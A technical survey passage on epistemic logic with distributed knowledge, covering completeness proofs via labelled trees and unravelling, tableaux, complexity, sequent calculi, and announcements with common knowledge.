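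A conflict between two agents can also make the group's compatible beliefs useless. Suppose a third agent, c, believes it is raining and has no opinion about the train, while a and b have no opinion about the weather. The beliefs of c are consistent with those of a and with those of b, but the group of three still believes everything. Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, propose two alternatives based on the largest subgroups whose beliefs are jointly consistent, here {a, c} and {b, c}. A group has *cautious* distributed belief in a statement if all of these subgroups have distributed belief in it, and *bold* distributed belief if at least one does. On the cautious definition, the group believes it is raining but has no view about the train. On the bold definition, it believes that the train has left and also that it has not, but it does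 not believe the conjunction.

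## Other repairs: unravelling and folding, and group relations taken as basic

The older method of proving completeness dates from the 1992 proofs by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi and by van der Hoek and Meyer. It starts from a model in which a group's relation may be smaller than the intersection of its members' relations, and converts it into a model in which the two are equal. Wáng and Ågotnes, who later wrote out the method in full, call it unravelling and folding. Other logicians see no need for the conversion, because they accept that a group may be able to tell apart worlds that none of its members can.

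### From a pseudo-model to a model

The construction begins by treating every group as an extra agent with its own relation, which is used to evaluate D_G φ. The result is a pseudo-model if the relation of the one-member group {a} is a's own relation and each group's relation is contained in the relations of all its subgroups. These conditions correspond to the two axioms that connect groups, so the canonical construction satisfies them.

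The descriptions Γ and Δ from the four-world square form a small pseudo-model. The group {a,b} has its own relation, which links each description only to itself, so D_{a,b} p is true at Γ, as it should be, even though neither agent can tell Γ from Δ.

Unravelling replaces the worlds with paths. A path starts at Γ and records each step along with the agent or group whose relation allowed it. For now, each relation links paths only by steps with its own label, so a's relation uses steps labelled {a} and the pair's relation uses steps labelled {a, b}. Every path satisfies the same formulas as the world where it ends, because matching paths to their end worlds gives an ordinary bisimulation in which groups count as agents. Any step from the end world extends the path, and any link between two paths corresponds to a link between their end worlds.

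Unravelling overshoots, however. Let s be the path ⟨Γ⟩, and consider three paths that extend it by one step:

- s1 = ⟨Γ, {a}, Δ⟩
- s2 = ⟨Γ, {b}, Δ⟩
- s3 = ⟨Γ, {a, b}, Γ⟩

The pair's relation links s to s3, but neither a's relation nor b's does. The group relation, which was previously smaller than the intersection, is now larger than it.

Folding corrects this by enlarging each agent a's relation so that it also follows every step labelled with a group containing a. We can then discard the separate group relations and take intersections of the individual relations. The table shows which of these worlds or paths each relation links to the starting point.

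| Stage | a | b | Intersection | Pair's own relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-model, at Γ | Γ, Δ | Γ, Δ | Γ, Δ | Γ |
| After unravelling, at s | s, s1 | s, s2 | s | s, s3 |
| After folding, at s | s, s1, s3 | s, s2, s3 | s, s3 | not needed |

Folding does not change what a knows. After folding, a considers more paths possible than before, but every step that a's new relation follows belongs to a group containing a. In the pseudo-model, that group's relation lies inside a's, and a's relation is transitive, so a already could not distinguish the worlds at the two ends of a route made of such steps. Anything a knew at one of them was therefore true at the other, and a loses no knowledge. Folding also removes no links, so a gains none.

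The argument for a group G is similar. As in the direct tree, if all members of G have a link between two paths, every label on the route between them contains G, so G's own relation in the pseudo-model links the worlds where the paths end. Ågotnes and Wáng describe this match between the folded and unravelled models as a "trans-bisimulation", in which one link in the folded model may correspond to a chain of several in the unravelled one. They also require the unravelled model to be bisimilar to a pseudo-model, because the argument depends on the containment of relations, which unravelling destroys.

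### Which labels the steps should carry

Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2023) combine unravelling and folding in *Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge*. They label a step with a group only if adding any other agent would let the group tell the two worlds apart. A group's relation then follows every step whose label contains that group. In the example, a step from Γ back to Γ must therefore have the label {a, b}.

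Formulas with D_G do not depend on the restriction that labels be as large as possible, but other formulas can. Baltag and Smets also use pseudo-models to prove completeness for a language that can say "b knows at least as much as a". This comparison is true in the two-world model, where a and b cannot tell u from t even together. If we allow a step from u to t labelled only {b}, it leads to a path that a can rule out but b cannot, so the comparison becomes false in the tree. Under the restriction, the only step from u to t is labelled with both agents, and the comparison stays true. The direct tree also allows the smaller label, so it would need the same restriction.

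### How easily each method carries over

The older method works for any pseudo-model, so other proofs can reuse the conversion as a theorem. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) does this for coalition logic, which describes what groups can bring about. For every pseudo-model, there is a proper model and a function from the proper model's states onto the pseudo-model's worlds, such that each state satisfies the same formulas about knowledge as the world it maps to. The proof then only has to use this function to transfer what coalitions can achieve to the proper model.

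Another advantage is that the pseudo-model can be finite even when there are infinitely many paths through it. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (2025) first obtains finite pseudo-models for its logics of group knowledge and belief, then unravels them into paths from a fixed starting world.

The drawback is that each new operator needs a proof that both conversions preserve the truth of formulas containing it. For resolution, Ågotnes and Wáng prove that the pseudo-model, the unravelled model and the folded model still match after a group pools its information in each. Wáng and Ågotnes later found the method hard to adapt outside S5, because even the definition of a path may have to change. The direct tree is therefore probably the better choice for a new logic of knowledge or belief, while the older method has the advantage when a suitable pseudo-model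 is already available.

The direct tree fits similarity graphs especially well. In such a graph, each pair of states has a set of abilities that are not enough to tell the two states apart. An agent cannot distinguish the states if all of the agent's abilities belong to this set. In an example from *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs*, co-authors have five drafts of a paper. Author a can judge sections 1 to 3, and author c only section 4. Drafts 1 and 3 agree on the first three sections, so a cannot tell them apart, while c cannot tell draft 1 from draft 2. By combining their abilities, a and c can distinguish draft 1 from all the others.

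The paper defines distributed knowledge by taking the union of the members' abilities. This gives the same result as intersecting their relations, though the paper presents it as a departure from that approach. The union belongs to the set for a pair of states exactly when each member's abilities do, that is, when no member can tell the two states apart.

A labelled tree for K or KB is almost a similarity graph. Each agent gets a single ability of its own, and the set for two neighbouring states contains the abilities of the agents on the edge between them (for K, only in the direction away from the root). All other pairs get the empty set. An agent then fails to distinguish two states exactly when the edge between them is labelled with that agent. Similarity graphs must also be symmetric, which KB provides, and two different states must not be similar in every respect. Adding an ability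 that no agent has and no set contains ensures the second condition.

The translation does not extend to mutual knowledge, which the paper also introduces. A group has mutual knowledge on the basis of the abilities its members share. If each agent has only one private ability, two agents share none, so they would mutually know only what is true at every state. A tree for mutual knowledge therefore needs labels that record more than the agents on each edge.

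### Groups that can do more than their members

Goubault and colleagues also defend group relations that are smaller than the intersection as models in their own right. Their best example concerns three sensors, here called a, b and c, whose fields of view overlap. Each sensor can only count the targets it sees, and each sees exactly one. There are five possible configurations:

| Configuration | Sensors that see the same target | Number of targets |
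|---|---|---|
| abc | all three | 1 |
| ab | a and b | 2 |
| ac | a and c | 2 |
| bc | b and c | 2 |
| none | no two | 3 |

Every sensor counts one target in all five cases, so no sensor can tell any of them apart, and on the intersection account neither can the group. But suppose sensors working together can determine whether they see the same target. Then a and b can distinguish ab from bc, though not ab from abc, and all three together can identify the configuration. A model with a basic relation for each group represents this with only five worlds.

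The geometric version of these models grew out of distributed computing. Each point represents what one agent sees, and a world joins one point for each agent. With two agents a world is an edge, and with three it is a triangle. Two worlds share an agent's point if that agent cannot tell them apart. In a simplicial complex, triangles that share two points must also share the side between them, so a pair of agents can tell two worlds apart only if one of the agents can. In a semi-simplicial set, the triangles may share two points but have separate sides, so the pair can tell the worlds apart even though neither agent can alone.

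*Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) had already hinted at this by suggesting a new kind of point for every group, so that a model for n agents becomes a model for 2^n − 1. Three agents would give seven kinds of point, one for each non-empty group. *Synergistic Knowledge* (2024) also uses semi-simplicial sets, for global states that "consist of the same local states, but differ in their meaning", and gives a complete axiom system for the resulting notion of group knowledge.

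The geometry also clarifies how the pseudo-model relates to the tree. Γ and Δ become two edges joining the same two points, forming a circle. The four-world square becomes a ring of four edges that winds around this circle twice. If we unravel the pseudo-model and ignore redundant copies, we get a line that winds around the circle forever. Goubault and colleagues mention such a case, an infinite helix covering a circle. Because each knowledge operator concerns only neighbouring worlds, no formula distinguishes edges that eventually close up from edges that never do.

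A defender of the intersection account can reply that sensors need something to compare to find out whether they see the same target. Suppose each target carries one of three marks, no two targets share a mark, and each sensor records the mark it sees. Three records with three possible values give 27 worlds. A single record is compatible with all five configurations, so each sensor alone still knows nothing about the configuration. Two sensors can compare their records to learn whether they see the same target, and three can identify the configuration. Every group therefore knows the same facts about the configuration as in the five-world model, but here the group relations are intersections.

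This is a finite alternative to unravelling, which would turn the five worlds into an infinite tree. But it has more than five times as many worlds as the original and introduces marks that may be of no interest. Goubault and colleagues point out that size can be crucial when a program checks whether a formula is true in a model. Compactness is a good reason to use basic group relations as notation, but a weaker reason to think that groups really know more than their members' information implies.

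Physics may provide a better case for that conclusion. Goubault and colleagues mention that Baltag and Smets had used similar models to study observability in quantum systems. If a joint measurement reveals something that was not recorded in either part beforehand, the marks have no obvious counterpart.

### After two sensors pool their information

The two readings of the sensor example give different results when agents share information. Suppose there are in fact three targets, and a and b pool what they know. Each of them should now have the relation that the pair had before. It is harder to say which states the pair {a, c} should be able to tell apart, since c did not take part.

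The relation of the group {a, c} cannot stay the same. Before the exchange, a and c together could not rule out ab, the configuration in which a and b see the same target, but afterwards a can rule it out alone. If the relation of {a, c} did not change, a would know something that {a, c} did not, which contradicts the axiom that a group knows at least as much as any of its subgroups.

When Ågotnes and Wáng extend resolution to pseudo-models, they give {a, c} the old relation of {a, b, c}. The pair can then identify the configuration. A more cautious rule would give it only the intersection of the old relations of {a, b} and {a, c}. This also produces a pseudo-model, but the two rules lead to different results:

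| Model | Configurations {a, c} cannot rule out, by Ågotnes and Wáng's rule | By the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five worlds, basic group relations | none | none, bc |
| 27 worlds, recorded marks | none | none |

The cautious rule leaves bc open in the five-world model because nobody in {a, c} has compared the views of b and c. This would be reasonable if a and b had run a joint test and received only a yes or no answer. Ågotnes and Wáng's rule is reasonable if b gave a its record, since a could then compare that record with c's. So their rule fits sensors that have records to pass on, as in the 27-world model.

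Under the cautious rule, the resolution axiom fails for overlapping groups. Let q mean "there are three targets". The group {a, b, c} knew q before a and b pooled their information, but {a, c} does not know q afterwards. If the language can describe only the configuration, the five-world and 27-world models satisfy the same formulas with D_G before the exchange but different ones afterwards. No reduction axiom in that language can therefore determine the outcome, for the same reason that individual knowledge could not determine the result of a meeting in the four-world square.

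Ågotnes and Wáng prove that their form of resolution preserves bisimulation between models with basic group relations, so under their rule the two models continue to agree however often groups pool their information. Anyone who wants basic group relations to be more than a shorter notation therefore has to say what happens when members communicate, and needs a reason to reject this rule, which the sensor example does not supply.

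### Why the axioms cannot decide

The axioms for distributed knowledge do not help to choose between the two positions, because both classes of models validate the same formulas with D_G. Unravelling and folding confirms this by turning a pseudo-model into a model whose group relations are intersections. A formula that is false at a world of the pseudo-model is also false at every path ending in that world in the new model. The same holds when resolution is added with Ågotnes and Wáng's rule, because their conversion also preserves formulas with R_G.

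Goubault and colleagues prove that this also holds when agents can crash. An agent that has crashed at a world has no links there, not even from the world to itself, so by the usual truth clause it "knows" every formula. Relations remain symmetric and transitive but are no longer reflexive, so the truth axiom holds only for groups whose members are all still running.

The unravelling also requires here that if two groups are running at a world, their union is running there too. Otherwise a path could be linked to itself for each of the two groups but not for their union, and the union's relation would not be the intersection of the two groups' relations. This cannot happen in S5, where every relation links every world to itself. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) uses a similar condition when it unravels pseudo-models for agents that may fail.

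No axiom expresses the requirement that group relations equal intersections, although many other features of these models do have axioms, such as that no agent ever crashes or that at least one agent is running at every world. A logician who assumes or drops the requirement therefore has to justify the choice by what the worlds and relations are supposed to represent.

### Intuitionistic distributed knowledge

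In intuitionistic logic, a statement counts as true only once someone has established it. States are ordered, and whatever is true at one state remains true at every later state. A knowledge relation must be compatible with this order, which raises the question of whether copying worlds can still repair the group relations.

Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, calls a frame *prestandard* if the relation of a combined group lies inside the intersection of the relations of the groups that form it, and *standard* if it equals that intersection. D_G φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state reachable by staying put or moving to a later state and then taking a step along G's relation. Balbiani also needs a separate operator for "φ is compatible with what G knows". In classical logic, this means that G does not know ¬φ, but intuitionistically neither operator can be defined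 from the other.

Balbiani proves completeness for six logics in two families. The first family follows the logicians Sergei Artemov and Tudor Protopopescu, who understand knowledge as the product of verification. It accepts φ → D_G φ, since anything true has been established, but rejects D_G φ → φ. In the frames for these logics, a group's relation leads only to the same state or a later one. The second family is closer to S5 and requires each group's relation to be an equivalence relation.

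Copying states can work in the frames for verification too, as a small example shows. The frame has a state r and a later state t. At r, the relations of a and b both lead to t, but the pair's relation leads nowhere. At t, all three relations lead back to t. This frame is prestandard but not standard, because the intersection of a's and b's relations leads from r to t and the pair's relation does not.

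We can replace t with two copies, t1 and t2, both later than r. The relation for a leads from r to t1, the relation for b leads from r to t2, and all three relations lead from each copy to itself. At r, the intersection and the pair's relation are both empty, so they are equal and the new frame is standard. If we map both copies to t, the order and all the relations match in both directions, so every formula keeps its truth value. Any formula valid on all standard frames of this kind is then valid on the original frame, which is not standard. So here too, no axiom can force the group relation to equal the intersection.

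The copies must fit the order as well as the relations. Agent a's relation leads from r to t1, and in these frames it can lead only to later states, so t1 must be later than r. A tree of paths for such a logic would therefore need both labels for the agents and a rule for when one path counts as later than another.

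## Adding common knowledge, and deciding validity without infinite trees

The direct tree construction proves strong completeness, which covers infinite sets of premises. Once the language includes common knowledge, no system with finite proofs can be strongly complete, because C_G p stands for infinitely many conditions.

Let G be {a, b}, and take the infinite set containing E_G p, E_G E_G p and all the longer formulas of this form, together with ¬C_G p. No world satisfies the whole set, because the E_G formulas together amount to common knowledge of p. But every finite part of it is satisfiable. Suppose the longest E_G formula in that part has n copies of E_G. Consider n + 2 worlds in a line, where a confuses the first with the second, b the second with the third, a the third with the fourth, and so on, and p is false only at the last. Since p is true at every world within n steps of the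 first, all the E_G formulas in that part hold at the first world. The last world is n + 1 steps away from it, so p is not common knowledge there.

A proof uses only finitely many premises, so the infinite set is consistent, and we can extend it to a maximal consistent set Φ. In the tree, p is true at every state that a and b can reach from ⟨Φ⟩ in finitely many steps. This makes C_G p true at ⟨Φ⟩ although Φ contains ¬C_G p, so the truth lemma fails.

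### Descriptions made from a finite list

Wáng and Ågotnes therefore settle for weak completeness, which means that every valid formula has a proof. To show that a consistent formula α is satisfiable, they build the tree from a finite list of formulas, the closure of α. Let N be the set of agents that α mentions, and treat K_a as D_{a}. The closure is the smallest set that meets these conditions:

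- It contains α and every subformula of its members.
- It contains the negation of every member that is not already a negation.
- If it contains D_G φ, it contains D_H φ for every larger group H within N.
- If it contains C_G φ, it contains D_H C_G φ for every group H within N that has a member in common with G.

As printed, the last condition covers only groups H that contain G. This must be a slip, because the proof also applies it to groups that overlap with G without containing it, such as {a}.

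A description is now a maximal consistent subset of the closure. For example, let α be C_{a,b} p. Its closure contains p, C_{a,b} p, the results of putting K_a, K_b or D_{a,b} in front of C_{a,b} p, and the negations of all five. In S5, the last four of these five formulas are equivalent, so there are only three descriptions:

| Description | p | C_{a,b} p | Where a, b or the pair can step |
|---|---|---|---|
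| 1 | true | true | 1 |
| 2 | true | false | 2, 3 |
| 3 | false | false | 2, 3 |

The set Φ agrees with description 2 on every formula in the closure. But E_{a,b} p is not in the closure, so description 2 does not rule out a step to description 3, where p is false. The conflict disappears because the closure leaves out the infinitely many formulas that caused it.

### Adjusting the relations

In the full tree, a group G can label a step from V to W if W contains every φ for which D_G φ is in V. With introspection, if V contains D_G φ, it also contains D_G D_G φ, so W contains D_G φ. A finite closure may not include D_G D_G φ, so Wáng and Ågotnes put the required property into the definition. In S5, G can label a step from V to W if V and W contain the same D_G-formulas. In S4, every D_G-formula in V must also be in W. In B, the original condition must hold in both directions, while K, D and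 T keep the original condition.

For S4 and S5, this is not quite enough. Suppose α contains both K_a p and D_{a,b} p. One description may contain both formulas, and another may contain D_{a,b} p but not K_a p. Their D_{a,b}-formulas are the same, so the definition allows a step labelled {a, b} from the first to the second. Agent a then cannot tell the two states apart, and there can be a further step for a from the second state to one where p is false. Since a's relation is transitive, K_a p is false at the first state, although its description contains K_a p.

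The remedy is to compare the D_H-formulas for every subgroup H of G, not only for G itself. *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge* (Murai, Liu and Sano, 2026) defines its relations for S5 this way. With this change, the rest of the proof holds.

The states are again finite paths, now made of descriptions from the closure and groups within N. If the closure contains k formulas, not counting negations, there are at most 2^k descriptions, and n agents form 2^n − 1 groups. But the tree is still infinite, because a path can repeat the same descriptions and groups any number of times. In the example, ⟨2⟩, ⟨2, {a}, 2⟩ and ⟨2, {a}, 2, {a}, 2⟩ are three different states.

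### The existence lemma for common knowledge

The existence lemma for D_G changes little. The new description must agree with the old one on the D_H-formulas of all subgroups H, and the introspection axioms ensure that this is consistent. For common knowledge, we must show that if C_G φ is in the closure but not in a description V, then a finite chain of steps by members of G leads from V to a description without φ.

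The proof uses the induction rule for common knowledge: if χ → K_a(χ ∧ φ) is provable for every a in G, then so is χ → C_G φ. Call a description safe if no chain of steps by members of G leads from it to a description without φ. We show for S5 that every safe description contains C_G φ:

1. There are finitely many safe descriptions, and each is a finite set. Join the formulas of each with "and", then join the results with "or". Call the resulting formula χ.
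2. χ implies φ, because every safe description contains φ. (Otherwise a chain with no steps would already lead to a description without φ.)
3. χ implies K_a χ for every a in G. If it did not, some safe description V would be consistent with a considering a world possible where χ is false. This world fits some description W that is not safe. By introspection, V and W contain the same K_a-formulas, so a can step from V to W. A further chain leads from W to a description without φ, so V is not safe after all.
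4. χ therefore implies K_a(χ ∧ φ) for every a in G, and by the induction rule it implies C_G φ. Every safe description implies χ, so it contains C_G φ.

The first step requires a finite closure, because infinite descriptions would make χ infinitely long, and so not a formula.

The truth lemma also requires the converse, that φ holds at every state the members of G can reach from a state whose description contains C_G φ. This follows from the axiom C_G φ → K_a(φ ∧ C_G φ) for every a in G. If an edge is labelled with a member a of G and the description at one end contains C_G φ, then by the axiom it also contains K_a C_G φ. Because K_a C_G φ is in the closure, the description at the other end contains it too, and therefore contains C_G φ. Repeating this argument for each edge shows that φ holds at every state along the chain.

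Wáng and Ågotnes prove weak completeness this way for K, D, T, B, S4 and S5 with both distributed and common knowledge. The language can have infinitely many agents because any one formula contains only finitely many.

### Deciding validity with tableaux

Because the axiom system is complete, listing all proofs one by one will eventually produce a proof of any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, the search never ends, so completeness alone does not give us a way to decide validity.

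Because the closure is finite, we can make the search finite by using the descriptions as worlds and giving each group its own basic relation. This produces a pseudo-model with at most 2^k worlds, which unravelling and folding turn into a proper model. So a formula is satisfiable exactly when some pseudo-model with at most 2^k worlds satisfies it, and there are only finitely many to check. But for k = 20, this already means checking every pseudo-model with up to about a million worlds.

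In *Tableau-based decision procedure for the multi-agent epistemic logic*, Goranko and Shkatov (2008) make the same complaint about an earlier proof that the logic is decidable, which also amounts to listing finite models. They replace it with a tableau, a systematic search that breaks a formula into simpler requirements. Their logic is S5 with common and distributed knowledge only for the group of all agents, so they write C and D without subscripts.

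The tableau searches for a Hintikka structure. This is a set of states whose labels contain only the formulas that matter for the one being tested. The main conditions are:

- A label with K_a φ also contains D φ, and a label with D φ also contains φ.
- A label with C φ also contains K_a(φ ∧ C φ) for every agent a.
- A label with ¬C φ also contains ¬K_a(φ ∧ C φ) for at least one agent a.
- If a label contains ¬K_a φ or ¬D φ, a step of the corresponding kind leads to a label with ¬φ.
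- If a label contains ¬C φ, some finite chain of steps leads to a label with ¬φ.

Common knowledge causes two difficulties. First, K_a(φ ∧ C φ) is longer than C φ, so breaking formulas down is not guaranteed to end, and the procedure needs extra bookkeeping to stay finite. Second, a search can postpone a requirement forever. In the example with three descriptions, a path could go from description 2 to another copy of description 2, and so on forever. Each step meets the third and fourth conditions, but the path never reaches a state where p is false. The last condition excludes structures that offer only such paths.

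Goranko and Shkatov prove that a formula is satisfiable exactly when it has a Hintikka structure. They turn the structure's relations into equivalence relations, which yields a pseudo-model, and then unravel the pseudo-model into a tree. Each step of the group relation becomes an edge labelled with all the agents, and every other edge is labelled with a single agent. They do not need labels of intermediate size because the language has no operators for smaller groups. As in the direct tree, the group relation then equals the intersection of the agents' relations. The proof that the procedure is correct uses this infinite tree, but the procedure never constructs it.

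The 2012 paper *Tableau-based decision procedure for the multi-agent epistemic logic with all coalitional operators* extends the approach to common and distributed knowledge for every coalition.

### How hard the problem is

The tableau of Goranko and Shkatov takes at most exponential time in the length of the formula. Earlier results on common knowledge imply that this worst-case bound can't be essentially improved, so the problem is ExpTime-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any other problem that can. This holds when there are at least two agents, since with only one, K, D and C all mean the same thing. Goranko and Shkatov expect their procedure to take far less time than the worst case for most formulas, because it creates states only when it needs them.

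Without common knowledge, deciding validity in S5 with two or more agents is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take a long time. Adding distributed knowledge does not change this. A program can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory, and the branches are short because their length depends on how deeply the formula nests its knowledge operators. A formula with ¬C_G φ, in contrast, may require an exponentially long chain before φ becomes false, so common knowledge makes the problem harder. Adding distributed knowledge to a logic with common knowledge does not change the complexity class either, although it causes most of the difficulty in the completeness proofs.

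### Sequent calculi

We use sequent calculi to construct proofs and tableaux to search for models. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all formulas in Γ are true, at least one formula in Δ is true. To look for a proof, we start with the sequent we want to prove and apply the rules backwards.

In *Proof Theory for Distributed Knowledge*, Hakli and Negri add names for worlds to the formulas. To prove that D_G φ is true at a world x, we introduce a new world y, assume that no member of G can tell x from y, and prove φ at y. This rule is the truth clause for the intersection account.

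In one example, agent 1 knows that A and B have the same truth value, and agent 2 knows that agent 3 knows whether A is true. Since whatever an agent knows is true, agent 3 does know whether A is true. If agent 3 knows that A is true, then A is true at every world that neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can rule out. B is also true at those worlds, because agent 1 knows that A and B have the same truth value. So agents 1 and 3 have distributed knowledge of B. If agent 3 knows that A is false, they have distributed knowledge of ¬B by the same argument. We need agent 2's knowledge only to identify which agents can together determine whether B is true.

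The calculus covers agents with any combination of reflexive, transitive and symmetric relations. Hakli and Negri prove completeness by deriving the known axioms, so their proof relies on path models only indirectly, through the older proofs that those axioms are complete. They also prove that the calculus does not need the cut rule, which derives a sequent by first proving some formula φ as an additional alternative and then using φ as an assumption. The rule makes automatic search difficult because φ can be any formula. Hakli and Negri leave the proof that the search always ends to future work, though they expect distributed knowledge to cause no difficulty.

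Other calculi don't name worlds. *Agent Interpolation for Knowledge* (2025) reports that Murai and Sano found cut-free calculi of this kind for logics such as K, D and S4 with distributed knowledge, but not for S5. *Uniform Agent-interpolation of Distributed Knowledge* (2026) proves that the calculi for K, D and T with distributed knowledge don't need the cut rule and are decidable.

#### Restricting cut when it cannot be removed

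Murai and colleagues treat S5 and two logics of belief, K45 and KD45, in which agents have full introspection but may be wrong. (KD45 also requires each agent's beliefs to be consistent.) In all three, some valid sequents have no proof without cut. Their example is:

⇒ K_a ¬K_a p, D_{a,b} p

Either a knows that a does not know p, or a and b have distributed knowledge of p. With cut, the proof splits on whether a knows p. If a does not, the first alternative follows by negative introspection. If a does, then a and b also have distributed knowledge of p, which is the second alternative.

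Without cut, we have to introduce one of the two formulas last. If it is K_a ¬K_a p, the rule requires us to drop D_{a,b} p, since {a, b} is not contained in {a}, and the remaining formula is not valid. If it is D_{a,b} p, we are left with the alternatives p and K_a ¬K_a p. To introduce K_a ¬K_a p at the next step back, we have to drop p, and again what remains is not valid. Murai and colleagues call the result surprising for the two logics of belief, because those logics do not need cut when distributed knowledge is left out.

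However, the cut in the example uses K_a p, which already occurs inside the sequent we want to prove. Such a cut is called analytic, and Murai and colleagues prove that analytic cuts are enough in all three logics. If a sequent has no proof using only analytic cuts, they consider all pairs of sets Γ and Δ of its subformulas for which Γ ⇒ Δ has no such proof either, and keep the pairs that contain all their own subformulas. These pairs are the worlds of a finite pseudo-model. At each world, the formulas in Γ are true and those in Δ are false, and the original sequent is false at one of the worlds. Trees of paths are needed only to pass from pseudo-models to models whose group relations are intersections.

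The theorem also yields a decision procedure, though Murai and colleagues do not state this as a result. Every formula in a proof with analytic cuts is a subformula of the final sequent. If we ignore repetitions, these subformulas can form only finitely many sequents, so we can work out which ones have proofs.

Murai and colleagues then allow the empty group, whose distributed knowledge is whatever is true at every world of the model. For this language, they sketch the unravelling explicitly. They start all paths from one world and assume that every other world can be reached from it. This assumption loses some generality, because removing an unreachable world can change which formulas are true at every world. Starting paths from all worlds avoids the problem and gives a collection of trees instead of a single tree.

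Craig interpolation also follows. If φ → ψ is provable, then φ → χ and χ → ψ are provable for some formula χ containing only propositions and agents that occur in both φ and ψ. For example, K_a p ∧ r implies D_{a,b}(p ∨ s), and K_a p is an interpolant. *Agent Interpolation for Knowledge* had left the question open for S5 with distributed knowledge, although Murai and colleagues credit Umemura and Sano with an earlier proof that uses models. A stronger version of interpolation also tracks whether each proposition occurs positively or negatively. *Agent Interpolation for Knowledge* points out that analytic cut is unsuitable for proving this version because the cut rule does not preserve the distinction.

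### Mixing common and distributed knowledge

The logics so far have separate operators for common and distributed knowledge. The common distributed knowledge of Baltag and Smets combines the two by applying common knowledge to groups whose members have pooled their information. *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge* (Shi, 2025) allows any finite combination of the two. If σ and τ are relations, σ·τ is their intersection, and σ+τ links two worlds if a chain of σ-steps and τ-steps connects them. The operator for b+c therefore expresses the common knowledge of agents b and c, and the operator for b·c expresses their distributed knowledge.

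In Shi's example, Bob and Carter play cards as a team against Alice. Bob and Carter have 25 cards each and share one more that both have seen, and Alice holds the last card of the 52. Alice then looks at the shared card, while Bob and Carter look at Alice's. Everyone knows who is looking at which card.

Alice has now added the common knowledge of Bob and Carter to her own, so her new relation is a·(b+c). Bob has the distributed knowledge of {Alice, Bob}, and Carter has that of {Alice, Carter}, so the relation for what Bob and Carter commonly know is (a·b)+(a·c). Bob has seen 27 cards and can infer that Carter holds the other 25, and Carter can likewise infer which 25 Bob holds. So Bob and Carter commonly know where all 52 cards are, while Alice knows only the shared card and her own.

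Shi asks whether Bob and Carter will always commonly know at least as much as Alice after an exchange of this kind. They will, because every step along a·b or a·c, and every chain of such steps, is also a step along both a and b+c. The card game shows that the converse can fail. In algebraic terms, equivalence relations form a lattice under these two operations, but the lattice need not be distributive. Shi's axioms combine the lattice laws with the S5 axioms and principles for + like those for common knowledge.

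A labelled tree cannot represent the card game. Suppose that a·(b+c) links two states of a tree. Every edge on the route between them must carry a, and also b or c. Each edge therefore carries either both a and b or both a and c, so (a·b)+(a·c) links the states too. In a tree, Alice would therefore always know as much as Bob and Carter commonly know. Unravelling a model into a tree does not preserve the truth of formulas in this language, and neither the direct tree nor the older method can be used to prove Shi's axioms complete.

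Shi starts from a finite closure but builds a network with cycles, adding worlds one requirement at a time. If σ+τ links two worlds that have no chain of σ-steps and τ-steps between them, the construction adds such a chain as a second route. To keep intersections correct, Shi requires that any two connected worlds have a least relation connecting them, and that every relation containing it, and no other, connects them too. If two relations both connect the worlds, both contain the least one, so their intersection also contains it and connects the worlds. In a tree, the single route between two worlds ensures that intersections are correct. Adding a chain preserves Shi's condition because the chain uses both σ-steps and τ-steps, so only relations that contain σ+τ can follow it from end to end, and these already linked the two worlds.

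The result is weak completeness for S5 and S4. The network may grow forever, and Shi gives no procedure for deciding which formulas of this richer language are valid.

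## Labelled trees in logics where knowledge changes

The trees so far describe what agents know at one moment. A logic with updates also has formulas about what they will know after an announcement or a meeting. The extra work these formulas add to a completeness proof depends on whether we can rewrite each of them as a formula without updates.

If the language has distributed knowledge but no common knowledge, every consistent formula with announcements or resolution is true at some state of the labelled tree for static knowledge. Let φ be such a formula. The reduction axioms turn φ into an equivalent formula φ′ without updates. Since φ′ is also consistent, it is true at some state of the tree. The reduction axioms are valid, so φ is true at the same state.

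Two meetings in a row, R_G R_H φ, have no reduction axiom of their own, so Ågotnes and Wáng first rewrite R_H φ without R_H and then apply the axioms for R_G to the result.

We can represent a meeting of the members of G by changing the tree's labels. After the meeting, each member of G can follow an edge only if its label contains all of G, while outsiders can follow the same edges as before. We therefore remove the members of G from every label that does not contain all of them. In the tree for the four-world square, a meeting of a and b empties the labels {a} and {b} and leaves {a, b} unchanged.

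### Public announcements with common knowledge

Wáng and Ågotnes studied public announcements in a language with both common and distributed knowledge. Here rewriting fails. The obvious axiom would have the same form as the one for D_G:

[φ] C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G [φ]ψ)

Three worlds x, y and z are enough to refute it. Agent a cannot tell x from y, and b cannot tell y from z. Let p be true at x and z, and q only at x. Announcing p at x deletes y, which was the only connection between x and z. Only x can now be reached from x, so q is common knowledge there and [p]C_{a,b} q is true. But before the announcement, z can be reached from x through y, and [p]q is false at z. So C_{a,b}[p]q is false at x, although p is true there.

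After an announcement of φ, common knowledge depends only on chains that stay inside the φ-worlds. The static language can describe all chains from a world but cannot restrict them to φ-worlds. A larger version of the square proves that no other axiom would help. Its worlds form a ring of even size, with neighbours linked alternately by a and b. The atom p is false only at two worlds far apart, which divide the rest of the ring into two arcs. The atom q is true only at one p-world, which is in the first arc. A world s lies in the first arc and a world t in the second, both far from these three worlds.

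If someone announces p, the ring breaks into the two arcs. It is then common knowledge at t that q is false, but not at s. The static language cannot distinguish s from t, as we can show with a game between Spoiler and Duplicator that starts from these two worlds and also lets Spoiler move along chains. If Spoiler moves along a chain for {a, b}, Duplicator can move to the same world, because every world on the ring can be reached from both s and t. If Spoiler takes a single step, Duplicator takes a step for the same agent, and both remain among ordinary p-worlds. A step for the pair {a, b} can only stay at the same world. Duplicator can survive any given number of rounds if the ring is large enough, so no static formula is equivalent to [p]C_{a,b} ¬q.

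Distributed knowledge also adds expressive power that announcements and common knowledge do not provide, since D_{a,b} p can differ in truth value at bisimilar worlds. The full logic is therefore more expressive than both the static logic with C and D and announcement logic with C alone.

#### How the proof fits together

The completeness proof combines several older methods. According to Ågotnes and Wáng, it extends the proof for public announcements with common knowledge to cover distributed knowledge.

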